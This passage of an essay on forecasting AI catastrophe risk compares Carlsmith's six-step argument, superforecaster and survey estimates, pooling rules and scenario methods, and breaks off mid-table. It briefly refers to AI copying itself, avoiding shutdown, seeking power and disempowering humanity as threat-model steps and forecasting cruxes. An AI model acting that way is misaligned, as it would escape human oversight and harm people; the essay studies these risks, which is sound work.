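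In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland raises a different objection, that Carlsmith's steps describe avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. The difference matters if the danger recurs, because a 2% risk each year compounds to about 45% over 30 years. A forecaster who pictures a single dangerous system could easily miss this cumulative risk.

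People who look for extra routes to an outcome can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that almost any event will look likely if they slightly overestimate the probability of each of many routes and then add up the probabilities. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 65% if they are independent, and lower if they tend to happen together.

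### What the steps reveal about disagreement

Other people have assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did so without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3% overall, which he later raised to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Such estimates do little to answer the multiple-stage objection, because anyone who uses the same six steps is open to the same bias.

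The company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters to review the argument. Carlsmith gives their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Here they are beside his own numbers and some that Soares chose quickly:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
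| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters' median direct estimate of the whole outcome was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Part of this gap could come from multiplying medians that belong to different people, but the fallacy would also produce one. The effect was smaller but in the same direction for Soares, who had reached 77% with the three-step version.

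The table also shows where people disagree, which a single number can't. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the combined probability of the first four steps, which is 14% for him and 10% for them. Almost all of their 25-fold disagreement is about what happens after AI has done $1 trillion of damage. Part of that is about values, because whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe depends on what one thinks of the future the AI would create. Carlsmith thought the superforecasters' 40% on step 6 gave him less reason to change his mind because of this.

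Step 5 is more a matter of prediction. Carlsmith expected that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments would respond with research bans and intense cooperation. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought an AI that powerful would probably go on to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste smaller warnings, as he thought it had done with Covid-19. The choice between 5% and 69% therefore depends on how societies respond to disasters as well as on how AI works.

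### Steps with a shared cause

Suppose a forecaster gives each of six steps a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is hard to control and institutions cope badly, so each step has a 90% chance. In the other, each has a 10% chance. Any single step still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all six is now

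0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%

Conditioning each step correctly on the earlier ones gives the same answer, but it requires high probabilities that cautious forecasters avoid. Once the first step has happened, the odds are 9 to 1 that this is the dangerous world, so the second step has an 82% chance. The third step has an 89% chance, and each later step has a chance of about 90%.

The effect is large only if the two worlds are very different. If each step has a 70% chance in one world and a 30% chance in the other, the chance that all six happen is 5.9%. With 60% and 40%, it is 2.5%. The forecaster therefore has to judge how much the steps have in common.

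Carlsmith accepted that a shared cause matters and suggested making it a separate step. Silver, for example, could have estimated how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. But Carlsmith saw no strong causal link between how hard AI is to control, how soon it arrives and how well society responds. He thought the shared factor was more likely to be whose general view of AI is right, so if early events supported Yudkowsky's view, a forecaster should also trust it more on the later steps.

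### Turning each step into a range

Alex Bates replaced Carlsmith's single numbers with ranges in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest. The method came from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the universe seems lifeless, although many estimates made by multiplying several uncertain factors imply that it should be full of civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that once the uncertainty in those factors is properly included, it would not be surprising for humans to be alone.

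Bates borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin to decide whether to create ten billion other civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but finding none is no paradox because that outcome had a one in two chance.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, but Bates took the invention of AGI as given, dropped the 2070 deadline and separated deliberate misuse from loss of control. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

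A low probability for one step pulls down the whole estimate, and high probabilities for other steps can't offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that result unchanged.

With such a lopsided spread, the mean is far above the median. If two steps are each equally likely to have a chance of 3% or 33%, the four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. The median is about 1%, but the mean is 3.2%, because the 10.9% case contributes most of the total. Bates's main claim is about the median. He argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the runs.

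Readers of the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean risk across possible worlds. If one world in four has a 10.9% risk and the rest have 1% or less, someone who doesn't know which world they are in faces a 3.2% risk. This objection is right, and it shows why the method suits the Fermi paradox better. Multiplying the steps in the Fermi paradox gives a number of civilisations, which can average in the billions even if there is a good chance of none. For AI, the product is itself the probability of catastrophe, so uncertainty about it should be averaged.

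The same survey produced very different totals depending on how Bates combined the answers:

| Method | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| People's direct estimates, pooled by odds | 23% |
| Pool the answers to each step by odds, then multiply | 19% |
| Mean of the 5,000 runs | 9.7% |
| Median of the runs | Just under 3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool by odds | 2.3% |
| Pool all the runs by odds | 1.6% |

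Pooled by the same rule, people's direct estimates were ten times as high as the products of their own steps. The multiple-stage fallacy would explain this gap, but a few people who gave several very low answers probably account for much of it. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

Picking each answer separately also ignores any correlation between the steps. People who gave a low answer to one question were somewhat more likely to give low answers to others, and Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to this. If optimists are right or wrong about several steps together, the mean should be higher than 9.7%.

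A more basic problem is that the spread across runs shows how much people disagree, which isn't the same as how much the real risk varies. One person might think survival depends on a fair coin toss, while another thinks AI is equally likely to be very easy or very hard to control. Both would answer 50% in the survey, although only the second thinks we might discover that we live in a low-risk world.

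Bates argues that the spread can still change what people should do. For example, a homeowner might know that houses in the area have a 10% chance of fire each year, then learn from a builder that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all the others 1%. If there is an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring, the average risk is still about 10%, which is the right figure for pricing insurance. But the homeowner now has a good reason to find out who did the wiring. For AI, the equivalent would be research into which steps are really unlikely, provided it can give an answer in time.

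### Looking for decisive questions

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence of this kind in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 specialists concerned about AI risk. Participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

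At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, still more than a hundredfold apart, and many of those who had changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

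The participants also searched for "cruxes", the questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. Otherwise, the groups mostly wanted different evidence, with concerned participants caring most about progress in alignment research and sceptics about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power. Economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which get much more public attention, were weak cruxes for both groups.

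Even one of the top questions would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides give different probabilities to its answers, and these groups mostly didn't differ enough on events before 2030. Suppose a concerned person's estimate is 20%, and it would rise to 26% if the answer were yes and fall to 16% if it were no. If she gives yes a 40% chance, she expects her estimate after the answer to average 20%, as it must if she is consistent. A sceptic who gives yes only a 10% chance expects her estimate to average 17%.

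They differed more about the longer term. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates were fairly similar for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing.

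Concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. One reader suggested that this difference comes from the positions they were defending. Sceptics can point out that nothing like the predicted outcome has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain how it would come about.

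### Checking a decomposition

A forecaster can catch many of these errors before publishing a number:

1. **Estimate the outcome directly first.** Write the number down before multiplying. If the product is five times lower, as it was for the superforecasters, find out which number is wrong before choosing one.
2. **Describe the world at each step.** Before estimating step 5, write a few sentences about how steps 1 to 4 came to happen and what that reveals about companies, governments and the technology. If the answer would be 95%, write 95%.
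3. **Pull out shared causes.** If one fact would change several steps, estimate the outcome separately with and without it, then average the two results by how likely the fact is.
4. **Merge and split steps.** Have someone who hasn't seen the first version estimate a shorter one. A large change in the total means that the layout is affecting the answer.
5. **Break down the opposite outcome too.** List what would have to go right, and check that the chances of success and failure add up to 100%.
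6. **Add the missing routes.** Give them an explicit number, and count any overlap between them only once.
7. **See which steps could move the total.** Doubling Carlsmith's 40% for step 3 would double his result, but raising step 6 from 95% to 100% would hardly change it. More research on step 3 is therefore worth much more.

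## Handling small chances of catastrophe

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument put the chance of the whole outcome at 1%, although their estimates for the steps multiplied to 0.2%. This difference matters more than it would on most subjects because the possible harm is so large. If the outcome were the death of all eight billion people, the expected deaths (the probability times the number who would die) would be 80 million at 1% and 16 million at 0.2%.

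Very small probabilities are also harder to estimate than ordinary ones. An argument that a disaster is very unlikely is often more likely to contain a serious mistake than the disaster is to happen. People's estimates can change enormously with the format of the question, and their past forecasting scores are little help in judging whose estimate is better.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

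Suppose physicists report a one-in-a-million chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if there is one, the total is

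0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possible flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a billion, the total would only fall to 10 in a million. It would be more useful to have someone else check the argument, because halving the chance of a flaw would bring the total down to 6 in a million.

The 1% is the weakest number here because nobody knows what the mistake would be, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it being so high. Ord and colleagues give an example with a reported risk of one in a billion. They assume a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a risk of one in a thousand if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

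More than one paper in a thousand may well have a serious flaw. Biomedical journals retract only about 6 papers in 100,000. But Cokol and colleagues, whose work Ord and colleagues cite, estimated that the retraction rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted.

An unknown mistake could also mean that the physicists overestimated the risk, but an estimate of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose three people each think there is a 20% chance that their own reasoning about AI is badly wrong, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it were. Someone whose argument gives 0.1% should then say 1.1%, someone at 10% should say 9%, and someone at 99% should say 80%.

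The correction multiplies the most sceptical estimate by 11 but hardly changes the middle one. The results also depend heavily on the 5%, which is the risk a person would assume if they had no argument they trusted. People disagree about that number too.

Ord and colleagues accept that their paper could be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the reported risk of one in a billion rises to about one in ten million, still a hundredfold increase.

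### How safety arguments fail

A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The theory of Lord Kelvin's day didn't include radioactivity, so he estimated from heat flow that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

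The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, shows how easily the chance of such errors could exceed a small calculated risk. Some physicists had worried that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. One analysis used about 30 steps to put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong, more than a million times the calculated risk.

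The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions between high-energy particles had never destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

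Physicists have given even smaller probabilities of a catastrophe at the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is close to reliable enough to support a number that small.

The analysis Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings is more persuasive because it contains several arguments and gives no overall probability. Mangano and Giddings argue that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. Black holes that didn't evaporate would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge quickly, which is unlikely. If they could, natural collisions would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars, but astronomers can still see those stars. If each of the three arguments had an independent 1% chance of failing,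 the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

Low estimates of AI risk could have the same kind of support. Someone might argue that developers will be able to control their systems, and separately that governments would step in if they couldn't. But a very fast AI transition could make both arguments fail together, so the second adds less support than it seems to. There is also no natural record comparable to the surviving stars to check these arguments against.

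### What people have estimated

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined to include a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 1% from superforecasters and 6% from specialists for extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI specialists' median was about 3%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) quotes the AI specialists' figure from the tournament.

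AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. A second version of the question covers only cases where people can't control advanced AI, and a third repeats the first but adds "within the next 100 years".

In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, the general version had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

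In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel estimated the chance of a third kind of outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The experts made separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

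| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% |

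These rows can't show whether opinion has changed, because the outcomes differ. An outcome in which people survived but lost all power over their future would count only in the researchers' row. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. It is therefore wrong to report that researchers see a 10% chance of extinction.

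A low threshold for harm can make a catastrophe sound much more likely. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In a study that IDM describes, 272 experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10% likely to cause "catastrophic" harm by 2030, but that category included any loss of over $100 billion.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In 2023 the general AI Impacts question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when the audience at a public event at Harvard was asked a similar question. The mean was probably higher in large part because the people who came were already interested in the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works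 on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Such statements show what some well-informed people believe, but the people who volunteer them are not a random sample of those who know the technology.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a complaint that the wording of AI Impacts' survey questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. Asking about extinction may well make it seem more likely. A higher response rate among worried researchers is a less convincing explanation for the 2023 result, because respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

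### Percentages and odds

Psychologists have long known that people handle tiny probabilities inconsistently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it far too much weight once asked to think about it. Respondents to a survey on extinction have to think about it, so they may give it too much weight.

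When the institute surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament, some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

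The survey changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which one mattered. One reader of the results thought it was the format, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test that included likelier events, such as a coin landing tails. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most specialists already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

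AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5% when they mean something minuscule. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should have had more time to notice such a mistake, yet their numbers are similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. These are good reasons to think that most people who say 5% mean a substantial risk, but they are weaker evidence that people who say 1% mean 1% and not 0.01%.

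A forecaster can at least check for this inconsistency by writing the estimate as both a percentage and odds, then comparing it with familiar risks. A 0.5% chance is 1 in 200, which is slightly more likely than rolling three sixes in a row and far more likely than dying from lightning. If 1 in 200 feels much too high, the forecaster probably meant 0.5% as a way of saying "very unlikely".

### Why scores don't settle it

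Good scores can show that a forecaster can tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance, but they are weak evidence that the forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%. If the right probability is 1%, someone who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and someone who says 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998, which is worse by less than 0.0001. Clearly distinguishing that gap from luck would take about 2,000 independent questions.

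With only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% gets the better score. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, needs about half as many questions to tell the forecasters apart, but that would still require more global catastrophes than anyone could learn from.

The tournament's organisers therefore measured how well each person predicted the other participants' forecasts, as a substitute. People who did this well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That might reflect better judgement, but a person can know exactly what everyone else thinks and still share their mistakes.

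### Averaging a very small number

Pooling rules that give similar results for ordinary probabilities can differ widely when some forecasters give very small ones. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean of these two forecasts is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds is √(0.0012 × 0.25), or 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

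The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the higher estimate, and the geometric mean depends mostly on the lower one. If the sceptic had said 0.012%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.5%. This is a serious weakness in the geometric mean, because people find the size of a very small number hardest to judge, and changing the question's format might move their answer by more than a factor of ten.

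The arithmetic mean is better justified here because the two sides hold rival overall views, and a planner can weight each by how likely it is to be right. Equal weights give 10%, while a planner who is 90% confident in the sceptics gets 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.1%. The geometric mean of 1.7% is equivalent to giving the concerned view a weight of 8%. The weight is a matter of judgement, but it is easier to debate openly than the choice between two formulas.

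### Are these numbers fit for policy?

Even people who publish such estimates can dismiss them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not act on guesses about the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can't justify these probabilities to someone who doubts them. No past event is similar enough to provide an estimate. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, which is no more reliable when expressed as a number.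 A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve the problem, because it can't show skill at estimating tiny risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess reasonable people reject is not enough. They would prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

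AI Impacts replies that every policy, including leaving AI alone, depends on a guess about the future. Governments that ignored researchers' guesses would still rely on somebody's, probably one that nobody had written down. The surveys have also corrected the common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and that correction holds even if none of the numbers are accurate. AI Impacts agrees that the numbers are rough and thinks that urgently studying the danger would often be a better response than acting on the exact figures.

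*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in cold weather. The engineers had no large trials to support a probability of disaster, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. The comparison is partly fair, but the engineers had seen damage to the relevant seals on earlier flights, which is better evidence than anyone has about extinction from AI. Hindsight also makes the example look stronger, because people remember the warnings that came true.

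Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can defend the difference between 3% and 10%. Whether this matters depends on the policy. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 0.38%, it would prevent about 3 million expected deaths, and if the risk is 10%, it would prevent 80 million. A cheap safeguard would be worthwhile in both cases, so the disagreement wouldn't matter. A decade-long ban on AI research would have huge downsides, and the case for it might depend on which estimate of the risk is right.

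### Giving a range

One way to be honest about a weak estimate is to publish a range of probabilities. The formula for flawed arguments gives a simple method. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 1% if her main argument is sound, that there is a 10% to 40% chance that it is flawed, and that the risk is between 1% and 20% if so. Using all the low values gives

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

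and using all the high ones gives

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%

She can then report a risk of 0.2% to 9%. More work on the risk given a flaw could narrow this range more than work on the first estimate. If she could show that the risk given a flaw is at most 5%, the top of the range would fall to 2.6%. Narrowing the first estimate from 1% to 0.5% would lower it only to 8.3%.

The ends of a range are also guesses, and because they combine the most extreme value of every input, the range can soon become too wide to be useful. Readers may assume that the middle is the most likely value, although the forecaster never said so. A forecaster who has a view about which values are more likely should average them, for the reason given against Bates's use of the median. Ranges are better for people who can't put weights on the values, or for groups that disagree about the weights.

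### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Lohn argues that ignorance matters much more than randomness in questions about AI catastrophe, and that one probability can't show how much of each there is.

His example is a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. What can you say about the chance of rolling a star?

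- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for it. You know of one star on six sides, so Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Only two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- **Probability**, if you assume the unknown sides are like the ones you have seen, is 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the die's three unknown sides. Lohn describes an event with a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

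The triplets can distinguish between people who give the same probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a confident claim that the odds are like those of rolling one particular side of a four-sided die. They might also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which case they have almost no evidence either way, and the little they have is three to one against catastrophe. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. A government might prepare for a catastrophe in response to the first person and fund research in response to the second.

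### Combining two experts

Lohn then combines the judgements of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result depends first on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining 85% and 80% are pure ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so evidence for it is absent only when both are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. Belief is therefore 32% and Plausibility is 100%.

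If the experts instead assign all their remaining weight to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert points to catastrophe and the other to no catastrophe.

Dempster's rule throws out the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and so multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

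Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplet and rescales the results to sum to 1. He calculates only the 30% case, but the other two entries below use the same formula. Each cell shows Belief, then Plausibility.

| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Dempster | Yager | Logarithmic pooling |
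|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% | 17%, 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% | 17%, 17% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% | 5.2%, 75% |

Two experts who said 15% and 20% can thus produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Some of this variation is useful because it comes from real differences in what the experts meant, but the rest comes from the rules. In the second row, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, the same as multiplying the experts' odds with a prior of 50%. With a prior of 10%, the same two forecasts would combine to 28%, so using Dempster's rule here amounts to assuming a 50% prior without stating it.

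Lohn acknowledges most of these difficulties. He says that the techniques can give strange and varied results, which he calls an important shortcoming, and that none is always best. He cites a work by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on how Dempster's rule can go wrong. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion, while each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they disagree, so the combined result is certainty that the patient has a tumour.

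Lohn also accepts that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility would still be trying to quantify something nobody knows. They might do worse than with probabilities because they have had less practice with these measures. However, people may find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn mainly aims to make communication clearer rather than to improve accuracy.

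A less obvious problem is converting a triplet back to a probability, which most decisions still require. Lohn divides *C* by *C* + *N*, ignoring *I*. This gives a 100% probability of catastrophe for an expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], who is mostly ignorant but has no evidence against catastrophe. Another standard method splits the ignorance evenly and gives 57.5%. For the die, Lohn's formula gives 33% and an even split gives 42%. Using Laplace's rule to estimate the unknown sides from the three visible ones gives 37%.

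The choice affects Lohn's claim that sceptics at 0.1% and concerned people at 25% could have identical Belief in catastrophe, for example with the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. If the ignorance is split evenly instead, the same triplets correspond to probabilities of 25% and 50%, so a 250-fold disagreement becomes a twofold one.

Lohn wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These two questions are more useful than the arithmetic. Answers in plain words would show whether an expert's 5% comes from a detailed argument or from having no idea, and nobody would have to choose between Dempster's and Yager's rules for combining evidence.

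### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd results when the stakes have no limit. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can keep raising the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. If you always chose the option with the largest expected value, anyone could control your decisions by promising a large enough reward.

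Ord and colleagues consider the related worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can completely rule out disaster. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks cancel out. The same reply partly works against the mugger, who might just as easily reward people who refuse. It fails when there is a specific reason to think one option is more dangerous, however small the danger, and philosophers have not agreed on what to do then.

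*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This is true of the estimates reported above. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million, so one can argue for taking the risk seriously without counting trillions of future lives. People can still disagree about whether the evidence supports estimates this high.

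The problem of tiny probabilities can return when people estimate what a single action achieves. A donation might lower the risk of catastrophe by one part in a trillion, and its estimated value might then depend on multiplying that guess by the number of people who could ever live. A 10% risk of catastrophe doesn't make this calculation more trustworthy, because the uncertain quantity is how much the donation changes the risk.

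## Writing scenarios that inform

Scenarios describe what the years before a catastrophe might look like, who could act, and what they would have to decide. A planner can't learn these things from an estimate that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Some scenario writers combine different outcomes of a few large uncertainties to get contrasting worlds. Others survey experts and look for patterns in the answers, or write a single path forward from the present.

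### Crossing uncertainties

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five futures against which government departments can test their policies. The Office worked out its method in 2023, with more than 70 experts:

1. Choose the uncertainties. Each has to be both very important and very uncertain, since an important trend that everyone can predict belongs in every scenario. The Office chose AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics.
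2. Set the extremes. For each uncertainty, the builders described two outcomes for 2030 that were far apart but still plausible.
3. Combine and prune. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 2⁵, or 32, possible worlds. The builders checked every outcome against every other and dropped the worlds whose parts didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.
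4. Write the stories, using research and expert advice to fill in how each world came about.

For the 2026 edition, the Office made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. These are the ends of each scale, with the scores of two scenarios:

| Uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
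|---|---|---|---|---|
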